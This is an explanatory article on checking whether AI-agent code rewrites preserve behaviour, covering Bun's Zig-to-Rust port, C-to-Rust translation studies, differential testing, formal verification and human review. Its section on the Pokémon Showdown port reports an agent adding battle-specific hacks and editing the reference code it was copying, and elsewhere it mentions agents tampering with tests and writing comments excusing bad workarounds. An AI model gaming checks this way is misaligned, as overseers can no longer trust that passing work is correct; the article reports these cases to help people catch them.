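A rewrite can compile, pass every test and still behave differently from the old program. The compiler checks that the new code follows the rules of its language, but does not compare it with the old code. Each test covers only the inputs its author chose, so tests with round prices could miss the extra cent in the shop example. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, recommends treating a passed test as evidence about the behaviour it tested, not as proof that two programs are equivalent.

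### Four mistakes in Bun's port

Bun's port passed more than 60,000 tests on Linux alone, and the team did not skip or delete any. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, most of which Sumner traced to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. Comparing the two versions line by line is a poor way to find such mistakes because the lines look the same. Sumner describes four of them in detail.

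One mistake involved an assertion, which states something that should be true at that point in the program and stops the program if it isn't. Programmers often want these checks while testing (in a "debug build") but not in the faster version they give to users (a "release build"). This assertion also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a programmer edits it, and then checked the result. The Zig version added the file in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the whole line from release builds, so the file never reached the list, and page refreshing broke for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages. The line was valid Rust, so it compiled. Debug builds worked correctly, so a test could catch the mistake only by using a release build and recreating the conditions in one of those projects.

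Another mistake let a stray byte crash the program. UTF-16, one way of storing text, uses an even number of bytes for every character. If such text had an extra byte at the end, perhaps because a download had stopped early, Bun's Zig code rounded the length down and ignored it. The Rust function that replaced this code requires an even length and otherwise stops the program. The compiler couldn't catch the mistake because the length of a user's text isn't known until the program runs, and tests with undamaged text couldn't catch it because such text always has an even number of bytes. Bun now ignores the stray byte again.

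The third mistake was a placeholder that nobody replaced. Bun stores long filenames in a list, and when the list is full it adds overflow blocks, each of which should hold 2,048 names. The port used 64 as a stand-in, with a comment explaining that a later phase would supply the real value. Sumner's figures imply a main list of 8,192 names and up to 4,095 blocks, which gives these limits:

- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = about 8.4 million names
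- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

The compiler accepts either 64 or 2,048, and a test would need more than 270,272 long filenames to show the difference. Some real projects had that many. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code, which miscounted by one at the very end of the list of blocks. The port had copied this mistake. Hardly any project would have reached the end of the list under the old limit, but some did under the new one, and Bun crashed.

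The last of the four put a stray letter on the screen. Bun builds coloured messages from templates that contain markers, such as `<r>` for "go back to the normal colour". The Zig version converted the markers before inserting the rest of the text, while the Rust version inserted the text first and then looked for markers in the finished message. Both orders usually give the same result, but one Bun command displays package names as clickable links, and the code for a link ends with a backslash. The Rust version read that backslash as part of the marker after it, so a package called "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". Both versions compile, and a test that prints a name without a link passes either way.

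### Details that look unnecessary

Agents can also lose behaviour because the code behind it looks odd or pointless, like the strange timeout that Babushka could explain only from an old chat thread. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found a related case in Zopfli, a compression program. The original C code produces some output even for an empty file because it writes a block before checking whether any input is left, an order that looks wrong. The Rust version, translated by an AI system called Syzygy, produces nothing for an empty file. Syzygy's developers reported that the translation had passed a million random tests, but every test input was at least 10 characters long.

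Error handling is especially easy to break unnoticed because tests often check only that an error occurred. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) describes a function that reads the next character of a text. If the bytes are invalid, the C version returns −1 and also hands back the first byte, so the calling program can determine what went wrong. An AI translation left out the line that restores the first byte. It still returned −1, but for one invalid pair of bytes it handed back 2 instead of 194. The library's tests checked only the −1. Hassnain excluded a similar difference in the same library, possibly this one, because the C program's result depends on how the compiler treats characters.

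Sometimes an agent merges two cases that differed for a reason. A CSV file stores a table as text with commas between the values. In the row `a,,b` the middle value is missing, while in `a,"",b` it is present but blank. A C library for reading these files has a setting that keeps the two apart, which matters if a missing phone number means the customer was never asked and a blank one means the customer has no phone. GPT-4o translated the library using a data type that can't represent a missing value, so both rows came out the same. The change in behaviour appeared in only 12 of the 360 cases that Hassnain ran. Merging two nearly identical functions carries the same risk, since the small difference between them may be why both exist.

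Changes in the order of operations can be even harder to find. Suppose a shop's program reserves an item and then charges the customer's card, and an agent rearranges the function so that it charges the card first. The outcome is the same when one customer orders an item that is in stock. But if two customers want the last item, the new version can charge one of them for something the shop no longer has. A test would have to run both orders at the same time to reveal this.

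A rewrite can change a program's speed without changing its results. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to make programs faster without changing their behaviour. In 208 of 1,080 runs, the new version gave the right results but ran measurably slower. Ordinary tests would accept such a version, but another program that waits only a limited time for its answer might start to fail.

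### When the tests change too

Tests protect old behaviour only if they stay independent of the new code. Some rewrites require changing the tests, because a test that calls a function by name stops working when an agent renames the function. An agent updating hundreds of tests for this reason could also change an expected total from $25.62 to $25.63, and a reviewer could easily miss that line among all the new names. Bun avoided this problem because its tests didn't depend on the language the program was written in.

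A system called His2Trans translated one small C library and replaced the library's tests with 14 of its own. The translation passed all 14, but none of them used the function that adds the first few characters of one text to another. In the translated version, that function adds all five characters of "hello" when the caller requests only one. Hassnain ran the original project's test for this function, and the translation failed it.

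Sometimes the tests are sound, but the translation system handles their results incorrectly. In a poker program translated by another system, SACTOR, one function returns "true" for every card. The program's test detected the error and printed a failure message, but it then exited with the code for success, and SACTOR checked only that code. A third system, RustMap, translated the compression program bzip2 and ran the new program's output through a recovery tool before comparing results. Every file the new program compresses starts with 5,000 extra zero bytes, so ordinary bzip2 can't open it, but the recovery tool repaired the files and the comparison passed.

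None of these examples requires an agent to cheat, though Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents passed tests by tampering with them.

### How often it happens

The most direct measurement comes from Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*. They asked six models to simplify or speed up 364 short Python programs and functions, and told them to return the original if they couldn't change it safely. They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour. They left out versions that failed to compile or took too long, which left 3,538:

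| Result | Refactorings | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 933 | 26.4% |
| Changed behaviour but passed the existing tests | 202 | 5.7% |

The share of rewritten versions that changed the code's behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests missed about a fifth of these changes. If every version that preserved behaviour passed the tests, about 7% of the versions a programmer would see pass had changed behaviour.

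More tests made little difference. One collection of programs had about 21 tests per program and another had three, yet the tests missed 22% of the changes in both. The extra tests may have repeated what the others covered.

These rates probably overstate the problem for today's agents. The models are several generations old, had one attempt each, and could not run anything. But the programs were much simpler than real business software, and the models changed the behaviour of longer programs more often.

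Hassnain tested larger and more varied code by taking Rust translations that eleven research systems had released and running them against the original C. A difference counted only if the C language defines what the original should do with that input. All eleven systems had released at least one faulty translation. These are the results for the five that had at least 30 translations to test and a recorded verdict on each faulty one:

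| System | Translations tested | Behaved differently | Of those, passed the system's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |

FLOURINE's check rejected all six of its faulty translations, but its developers released them anyway, apparently by mistake. Across all eleven systems, the checks accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the original and translated programs on an input that would reveal the difference.

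One of VERT's functions calculates hexagonal numbers using the formula n × (2n − 1), but the translation calculates n². Both give 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, but for 3 the old function gives 15 and the new one gives 9. About half of ACTOR's faults involved reading numbers typed by a user. C's usual functions accept a space before a number, or read "3.14" as 3 when the program wants a whole number, while Rust's standard function rejects both. Tests can miss these differences because the people who write them tend to type numbers neatly.

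The true number of faults is probably higher. When Hassnain planted bugs in the translations, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. However, several of the systems date from 2024 and used models of that time.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents worked on 60 tasks without seeing the tests used to grade their work, and a single difference in behaviour counted as failure. When they improved a program in its original language, 86.5% of attempts preserved its behaviour. When they rewrote code in another language, the rate was 65.0% for modules, typically under 200 lines, and 32.6% for packages of around 1,400 lines.

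These failures aren't directly comparable with the 5.7% above, because some of the code might also have failed the project's ordinary tests. But the agents submitted the code as finished, so they had either missed the differences or failed to fix them. The results also suggest that rewriting code in a new language is much riskier than changing it within the old one, and that the risk grows with the size of the code.

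Benchmarks that rely on a project's own tests can't measure changes in behaviour that those tests miss. Thillen and colleagues accepted a project into one such benchmark, CodeTaste, if it had at least 10 tests and at least 30% of them passed. GPT-5.2 passed the tests in 76% of the tasks that came with a detailed plan, but it probably preserved behaviour less often than that.

### How small risks add up

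Even a very reliable agent is likely to change something if it makes enough edits. If each edit has the same small chance of an unnoticed alteration, and the edits are independent, then:

**chance of at least one alteration = 1 − (1 − chance per edit)^(number of edits)**

With a chance of 0.1% per edit, or one in a thousand, the results are:

| Edits | Chance of at least one unnoticed alteration | Average number of alterations |
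|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 |

The chance per edit would have to be about one in 20,000 to keep the overall chance below 5% across 1,000 edits. At the 5.7% that Dristi and Dwyer measured, the overall chance passes 50% after 12 edits.

Bun's agents did far better than that, with one known regression for every 28,000 lines of Zig. That error rate would be exceptionally low for a programmer, but Bun had more than half a million lines, so it still meant 19 known regressions. There may be others that nobody has found yet.

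Real edits aren't fully independent, because an agent that misunderstands something may repeat the mistake everywhere. Suppose the 1,000 edits come in 10 groups of 100, and the edits in each group are either all wrong or all right. If each group has the same 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of any alteration falls from 63% to 1%. But any mistake would then affect at least 100 places, so the average number of alterations is still one. Repeated mistakes are easier to fix, though, once somebody finds the pattern, as with ACTOR's handling of numbers.

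The number of edits also depends on when the agent stops. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, gave five models 60 small, clean programs and asked them ten times in a row to keep refactoring. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. Most of the improvement in quality came from the first turn, and later turns mainly added code and more connections between its parts. The study's simulated user was deliberately demanding, and a real programmer would usually stop asking sooner. But a team that runs a clean-up agent every night could create the same situation, and each unnecessary edit would add a little risk.

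### When the new behaviour is better

Some changes in behaviour are improvements. With the Rust version of Bun, Prisma's database connections recovered after a pause, though the company said only that this particular failure had gone away, not every failure of that kind. Among the 160 faults in the C translations, Hassnain counted 12 in which the Rust version followed a bug fix or a recorded correct answer instead of the old C program. They count as faults because the aim was to copy the original, even where it was wrong.

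A test can fail because the new code is an improvement or because it is a regression. The Rust version of Bun failed one test because it could read a deeply nested file that the old version couldn't. The sensible response in that case is to change the test. But a team can also hide a regression by changing a test to match the new code, so somebody has to decide whether the new behaviour is an improvement.

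Even a clear improvement can break other programs. Suppose an old program exports a list of customers with a column headed "Adress". An agent rewriting the program corrects the spelling, and the shop's delivery software, which looks for a column called "Adress", stops finding any addresses. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright: if a program has enough users, each thing it observably does will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises.

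Bun's users ran into this after the Rust version became the stable release, which Bun (2026) announced on August 20. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four things that broke when a Japanese engineer moved two working programs from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. For example, the old version accepted a carelessly written settings file, but the new one stopped with an error until the engineer added quotation marks. A function called `writeHeader` had also disappeared, which caused another error.

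A change to how Bun reads data was more dangerous. One call to the `read` function returned all the waiting data in the old version, but in the new version it returns only the first piece, and the program has to call it again for the rest. A program that calls it only once doesn't crash, but carries on with part of its data.

Some of these changes were probably deliberate. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's tests than version 1.3 did. The closer match helps programs written for Node.js but can break programs that had adapted to Bun's differences.

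Version 1.4 combined the new language with these changes and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. A user whose program broke would therefore have had trouble telling whether the cause was a porting mistake, a bug fix or a deliberate change. A team can make this easier by first releasing a port that keeps the old bugs, then fixing them in later versions. The team would then be knowingly shipping faulty code, which may be unacceptable if one of the faults is a security flaw. If the bug is a misspelled column heading, the delay gives the owner of the delivery software time to prepare for the correction.

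## How can one check that the new code does what the old code did?

The most practical way to check a rewrite is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Programmers call this differential testing. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it takes far more work, and somebody has to state exactly what to prove.

The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows how each would apply to the shop's discount function. For three lines of $10.05, the old version charges $25.62 and the new one $25.63. Gradual release comes last because it limits the harm from mistakes that the other methods miss.

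| Method | What it covers | Would it find the extra cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Inputs that programmers chose earlier | Not if they chose round prices |
| Characterization tests | Outputs recorded from the old program | Only if someone recorded an affected order |
| Comparison on real traffic | What customers actually do | Yes, at the first affected order |
| Comparison on random inputs | Whatever the generator can produce | Almost at once, if prices include odd cents |
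| Proof of equivalence | Every possible order | Yes, because the proof would fail |
| Gradual release | A small share of customers | Only if someone checks the totals |

### Existing tests and recorded behaviour

The easiest check is to run the existing tests, but many of them call internal functions that won't exist in the new program. Anthropic's migration guide recommends first having an agent identify the tests that use the program from outside, for example by running a command. These can be rewritten to work on both versions, and other agents then check that the rewritten tests are as strict as the originals.

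If a program has few tests, a team can write characterization tests, which record what the old code does. A programmer picks an input, runs the old program and saves the result as the expected answer:

```python
def test_three_lines():
    # 25.62 is what the old code returned
    assert total([Decimal("10.05")] * 3) == Decimal("25.62")
```

The test fails on the new function even if nobody knows whether $25.62 is right, and someone then decides which total the shop wants. But the test covers only this one order, so its usefulness depends on the programmer having thought of a price like $10.05.

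An agent can read the old code to suggest test inputs, but the expected answers should come from running the old code. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that models writing tests respond more to how much of the code's text has changed than to whether its behaviour has. The models often missed small edits that altered behaviour. An agent that writes its tests from the new code may also record that code's total of $25.63 as correct, even if the old code gave a different one.

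Tests generated automatically by older tools can also miss faults. *SemaDiff* (2026) cites a study in which such tests missed some of the faults introduced by moving part of a function into a new function, which is among the most common refactorings.

### Testing the tests

A team should check that its tests can fail before relying on them. In Anthropic's guide, the team runs the tests on the original code, where they should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where they should fail.

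The team can measure how well the tests detect defects by planting many small ones, one at a time, and counting how many the tests catch. A planted defect might delete a line, replace "less than" with "at most", or move a rounding step. If the tests catch 170 of 200, they miss 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

The result also gives a rough idea of how many real mistakes remain. Suppose the same tests find 17 regressions during a port. If they catch 85% of all regressions, the port introduced about 20, so about three remain.

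That estimate is probably too optimistic, because real regressions tend to be harder to catch than planted ones. One of Bun's regressions appeared only in projects with more than 270,000 long filenames. The team can get a more realistic estimate by planting the kinds of mistakes that agents make, such as leaving out an email or treating a blank value as a missing one.

Some of the 30 uncaught defects may be harmless. For example, replacing "less than" with "at most" changes nothing if the two values are never equal. Somebody has to review the uncaught defects, and each one that does change behaviour means a test is missing. In the shop's case, if the tests missed a change to the rounding, a programmer would add an order with odd cents before any agent changes the function.

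Planting defects also reveals when the checking system is broken. SACTOR, for example, checked only the poker program's exit code, so it would have accepted a deliberately broken version.

### Comparing the programs on real inputs

A shop can save a week of orders, run them through both the old and new versions, and compare the totals. It can also compare the versions live by sending each new order to both while customers receive only the old version's answer.

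Real orders contain combinations that a programmer might not think to test. Suppose every price in the shop ends in 99 cents. A discounted $9.99 item costs $8.4915, so the old code drops 0.15 of a cent when it rounds the line. On three such lines the lost fractions add up to 0.45 of a cent, and both versions give the same total. On four lines they add up to 0.60, and the new total is a cent higher. A test with three realistic prices would pass, but a week of orders would almost certainly include one with four lines.

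The new program must not charge customers or send emails during such a comparison. The team can connect it to stand-ins that record each request without carrying it out, then also compare those requests with the old program's. This would have revealed the missing email in the UFMG study.

Recorded traffic also covers only the period of the recording. A week in May contains no year-end accounts and no 29 February, so the team has to add such cases by hand.

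Mike Krieger used a small version of this method for the port from Python to TypeScript. According to Anthropic's guide, Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both programs, and treated every difference as a bug. Agents worked on the failures until the results matched in all seven. Claude then designed broader tests and ran them on four consecutive nights, which found small faults that nobody had thought to test for.

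### Ladybird's two engines

The Ladybird web browser project made one of the strictest comparisons of this kind when it moved part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part turns a web page's JavaScript into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out.

Andreas Kling, Ladybird's founder, did the port with Claude Code and Codex. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) explains that the old and new versions had to build the same syntax tree, which represents the structure of the JavaScript code, and then produce identical bytecode. The port caused no regressions on the 52,898 tests in test262, a standard set for JavaScript engines, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once, so that the browser compared their output on every script.

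Comparing bytecode is stricter than comparing what appears on the page, because two different lists of instructions might draw one page identically and another differently. Comparing the bytecode reveals the difference on either page.

Because the bytecode had to match exactly, the Rust code had to copy details that no user would notice, such as which temporary storage slot the C++ version used for each value. Kling acknowledges that the result reads like translated C++ and expects to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the old version. The bytecode may no longer match exactly after that, so the team will have to rely more on its other tests.

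Ladybird (2026) turned the Rust version on by default on all platforms in the same month. In a short post about the port, Willison (2026) wrote that being able to compare output with a trusted existing program makes agents' work "much more of a safe bet". But Ladybird's output was unusually easy to compare, because the bytecode depends only on the JavaScript code. A billing system's output can depend on its database, the date and replies from a bank, so a fair comparison has to keep these the same for both versions.

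### Comparing the programs on random inputs

A fuzzer can generate far more inputs than a team could record. One that looks for bugs in a single program needs some way to recognize a wrong answer. Crashes are easy to recognize, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. A wrong total is an example. In a rewrite, the old program supplies the expected answer, so a few lines of code are enough to check the discount function:

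```python
import random

for _ in range(10_000):
    lines = random.randint(1, 5)
    prices = [Decimal(random.randint(1, 20_000)) / 100
              for _ in range(lines)]
    assert total_old(prices) == total_new(prices), prices
```

This code generates orders of one to five items costing between $0.01 and $200. The two versions give different results for more than a quarter of such orders, so the loop would usually stop within the first few and print the prices that caused the difference.

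However, if the generator produced only whole-dollar prices, the loop would finish without finding anything. A 15% discount on a whole number of dollars always leaves a whole number of cents, which needs no rounding. So somebody has to describe the possible inputs correctly. For their experiment on small Python programs, Dristi and Dwyer reused descriptions that GPT-4 had drafted and people had checked.

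Scientific programs need a looser comparison, because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. *Kaizen* (2026) tests AI translations of programs written for graphics processors and lets the user set how large a difference to ignore. A tolerance like this would be a mistake for the shop, because a comparison that ignored differences of one cent would miss the changed total for three lines of $10.05 and flag only longer orders.

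Random inputs may never reach the code that changed, especially in a large program. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to write tests aimed at the changes. Its tool lists the functions that a pull request changed and traces back through the program to find a function that a user could call to reach them. The model writes tests, and the tool runs them on both versions and reports back which changed lines the tests have not yet reached.

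The tests exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests to Python projects. Not all of these differences are mistakes, since programmers often change code to change what it does. In a refactoring, though, every difference needs an explanation.

The tool removes timestamps from the results before comparing them. It also runs each test a second time on both versions and discards the test if either version's two results differ. These steps prevent many false alarms but can also hide faults that depend on timing. If a shop's new code charged for the last item before reserving it, a test might fail on some runs and pass on others, and the tool would probably discard that test.

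### How much a clean run proves

Suppose both programs agree on every one of *n* random inputs. They might still differ on inputs that the test happened not to include. If they differ on a share *p* of all inputs, then:

**chance that n random inputs show no difference = (1 − p)ⁿ**

When this chance falls to 5%, *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate of differences is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For a program that handles a million transactions a day, the limits are:

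| Random inputs, all matching | Highest likely rate of differences | Differing results a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Even if the new code matches the old code in ten thousand test runs, up to 300 of the shop's customers a day could still get a different result. The shop would need three million matching runs to bring that limit below one customer a day.

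The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the program will receive in use. Recorded orders come closer to this than generated ones, though a thousand orders from one customer are weaker evidence than a thousand from different customers. The whole-dollar generator doesn't meet this assumption at all, so its clean runs are no evidence of how the code handles a $10.05 item. The formula also doesn't apply to tests that people chose by hand, such as Ladybird's 65,359.

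The limit applies to how often results differ, not to how much harm the differences do. Three one-cent errors a day would hardly matter, but three duplicate payments of $50,000 would.

### 2.4 million Pokémon battles

A hobby project shows that differences can remain after thousands of successful comparisons. The programmer vjeux used Claude Code to port Pokémon Showdown, which simulates battles from the video games, from JavaScript to about 100,000 lines of Rust. The programmer had never written Rust.

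The first attempt produced thousands of lines that compiled, but the agent had taken shortcuts. It defined a "move" in incompatible ways in two files, so the files did not work together. It also replaced complicated functions with "simplified" ones and scattered special cases for individual moves through the code. Because vjeux had not yet run the whole program, the mistakes accumulated unnoticed.

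To make the port more faithful, vjeux had Claude write a script that copied each original JavaScript function into a comment beside its Rust version. He used a script because Claude made mistakes when it copied the code itself. Splitting the port into one file per function also helped, since Claude had been reading the long files in pieces.

Both programs then received the same teams, choices and seed, a number that determines the sequence of random events in a battle, so they should play out each battle identically. The agent fixed differences in the first 100 battles, then moved on to 1,000, 10,000 and eventually 2.4 million. For three weeks it fixed about one problem every 20 minutes.

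The agent kept looking for shortcuts in this phase too. It sometimes added a hack to make one particular battle match, and sometimes edited the JavaScript comments it was supposed to copy. Moving on to new battles limits the benefit of such a hack, because a special case for one battle is unlikely to fix thousands of others. A team can apply the same idea by hiding some recorded inputs from the agent until the end. The agent should also be able to run the old program but not change it.

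At the time of vjeux's account, 80 of the 2.4 million battles still came out differently, or one in 30,000. A check of only 10,000 fresh battles would have had a 72% chance of finding no difference. An error rate this low hardly matters for a game simulator, but in a payment system with a million transactions a day it would mean about 33 wrong results daily.

### A packaged version of these checks

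*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes Anthropic's code modernization plugin for Claude Code, which combines several of these methods. The agent first turns the old program's behaviour into testable rules, each with a reference to the code it came from. A person approves the plan before the agent writes the new version. The agent then runs both versions on identical inputs, allowing only rounding differences declared in advance. It also generates unusual cases, and it plants defects to check that the tests catch them.

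The agent ends with one of three verdicts:

- **Proven**
- **Partly proven**, with a list of what is missing
- **Not proven**, which applies if the results differ, a test fails or nothing ran

Counting "nothing ran" as a failure is sensible, since a broken test setup can otherwise look like a success. But "proven" means something weaker here than in mathematics. Turner describes it as based on tests and comparisons, so the 3 ÷ *n* limit still applies to whatever inputs the agent generated.

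### What a mathematical proof covers

In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement about a program and proves it for every input the statement covers. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. People only have to read the statement, not the proof.

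Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest example so far. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic turned these tests into statements about all inputs under 64 megabytes, and Claude proved that the compiled test programs would always finish on those inputs without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work covered 239 such programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, adds that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

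These proofs would not have found the shop's extra cent. They concern a property of a single program, whereas a rewrite needs a statement about two:

- **A property:** for every order, the new function finishes without crashing.
- **Equivalence:** for every order, the new function returns the same total as the old one.

Both versions of the discount function have the property, but so would a function that charged every customer nothing. The equivalence statement is false, so it cannot be proved. An agent trying to prove it would get stuck on the rounding and might then find an order for which the two versions give different totals.

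The shop could prove a weaker statement instead. Rounding changes each line by at most half a cent, and the final total by at most another half. The two versions can therefore differ by at most half a cent per line plus half a cent, which is two cents for a three-line order. The owner could then decide whether that difference is acceptable.

Another option is to prove that the new program follows a written standard. OpenNET reports that Claude did this for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method. Two programs can follow the same standard and still behave differently, because the standard may allow several correct ways to compress the same file.

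The same project included an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language. Claude proved that it matched the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter, and the team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of them and differed on roughly 850, which OpenNET says were all known edge cases. A proof like this depends on a formal description of how CPython behaves, so testing against CPython itself is still useful.

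Every proof has limits like these. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a computer, so they don't cover faults that arise when several tasks run at once. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The proof covers one exact statement about the system, and the researchers warn against reading it as "xv6 is correct or bug-free". It took about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each of the system's 6,657 lines of code.

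Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the formal verification firm Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI can write much of a proof, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Deciding what to prove is easier for a rewrite, because the old program already defines an answer for every input, including the inputs it handles badly. But proving that the two programs are equivalent also requires formal models of both programming languages and of every outside service the programs use. Most teams would do better to prove equivalence for a small, important piece, such as a price calculation, and test the rest.

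### Gradual release with a way back

Some differences will appear only in real use. A team can limit the harm by giving the new version to a small share of its customers first, watching the results, and keeping the old version ready to take over.

A small release takes time to reveal rare faults. If a shop handles a million orders a day, sending 1% of them to the new program gives it 10,000. A fault that affects one order in a thousand would appear about ten times on the first day, while one that affects an order in a million would appear about once every 100 days.

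Somebody also has to recognize the fault when it appears. The extra cent could affect thousands of orders a day without causing a crash or an error message. The shop would notice it sooner if it automatically checked that the lines on each invoice add up to the total.

Switching back works only if the old program can still read the data the new one has saved. If the new program stores orders in a different format, the shop may have to convert them or lose them. The team should therefore practise switching back before the release, using orders saved by the new program. Even if the switch works, it doesn't refund a customer who has paid twice.

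## Who reviews a rewrite too large for people to read?

In the largest ports, AI agents review every change, while people read a small part of the code and concentrate on the instructions, the tests and the agents' findings. This can catch many mistakes, but code review has other purposes too.

### What review is for

When a programmer submits a pull request, a colleague usually reads it before it joins the main code. The colleague looks for mistakes and also judges the design, since working code can still duplicate something the project already has. After the review, at least two people know how the code works. Approval also makes someone answerable for the change. If it charges customers twice, the person who approved it can explain why they did and has the authority to reverse it.

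Tests and AI reviewers can find many of the mistakes. In a port that keeps the old design, people can make most of the design decisions when they write the translation rules, before any new code exists. Human review also spreads knowledge of the code and makes someone answerable for it, and those roles are harder to hand over to tests and AI.

### Why people can't keep up

At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines, which is more than a year of full-time work. If that reviewer is an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, the review would cost about $360,000, over twice the token bill for Bun's port.

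People can still read smaller rewrites. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes how agents helped replace the scripting engines inside SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring tool. The work changed about 77,000 lines in 10 major pull requests over about five weeks. According to the project, it succeeded only because someone who knew both the architecture and the users guided the AI closely.

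Some companies are aiming for a much faster pace. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a program of several million lines in months.

The last column shows how many people would have to read full time, 40 hours a week, to finish when the agents do:

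| Rewrite | Lines | Time | Hours to read once | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWalking | 77,000 | 5 weeks | 193 | 1 |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | 2,000 | 3 or 4 |
| Microsoft's goal | 1,000,000 | 1 month | 2,500 | 16 |
| Bun | 1,009,272 | 11 days | 2,523 | 29 |

The figure for Bun assumes that reviewers would read code for eight hours on each of the 11 days. All of these figures are probably too low, because few people can read code carefully for that long in a day.

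Agents can also change code faster than anyone could follow. Willison describes an Amazon tool for testing programs without using the company's paid cloud services. Agents made 29,684 commits in the project's first three weeks, an average of about one a minute. Claude Code also spent over 12 hours writing one of Willison's own projects from a one-sentence request, and he called the result "not remotely feasible to review".

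Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the same imbalance. The Messages API is the main way that other programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first Rust version of its core in about a week, but the company then had to find a way to confirm that it matched the Python version. Checking a rewrite of a live system can be harder than writing it, because users rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old version to check the new one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences.

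### The dispute over Bun's merge

In his account of the port, Sumner asked how anyone could review a million added lines. He relied on a large test suite, AI reviewers told to assume the code was wrong, and fixing the process that produced the code instead of the code itself. He also checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, and read "a lot" of the Rust beside the original Zig. Reading 400 lines an hour around the clock, he could have covered only about a tenth of the added lines in the 11 days.

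Kelley, the creator of Zig, asked why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop."

The tests had gaps. The first Rust release fixed 128 bugs that the Zig version had shipped with, and all 19 known regressions got through the same tests. But bugs found after release show only what the tests missed. The tests also caught many mistakes, as 972 test files failed when the Rust version first ran on Bun's servers. The tests also had less to check than Kelley's question implies, because the aim was to match the old program, and a bug copied from it did not make the new version worse.

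Kelley's word "unreviewed" is also too strong, since two AI reviewers examined every change and Sumner read part of the code. But these checks had gaps. The placeholder that limited long filenames got past the compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers, even though a comment beside it described it as a stand-in until a later phase. A person reading that line might well have asked whether the later phase had happened, and a search for words such as "stand-in" would have found it in seconds.

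Human readers would probably have missed other mistakes, such as the line that broke page refreshing, which looked almost the same in both languages.

The day after the merge, someone reported on Bun's public issue list that the new code failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that detects forbidden memory operations in Rust programs. Neither human nor AI reviewers had noticed the problem, which a suitable tool can find in minutes. Sumner's team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code.

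Sumner's third safeguard, correcting the process, works well for repeated mistakes. When agents began writing long comments to excuse bad workarounds, one new rule for the reviewers stopped it within hours. The safeguard doesn't help with one-off mistakes, such as the placeholder, and somebody has to notice a pattern before writing a rule against it.

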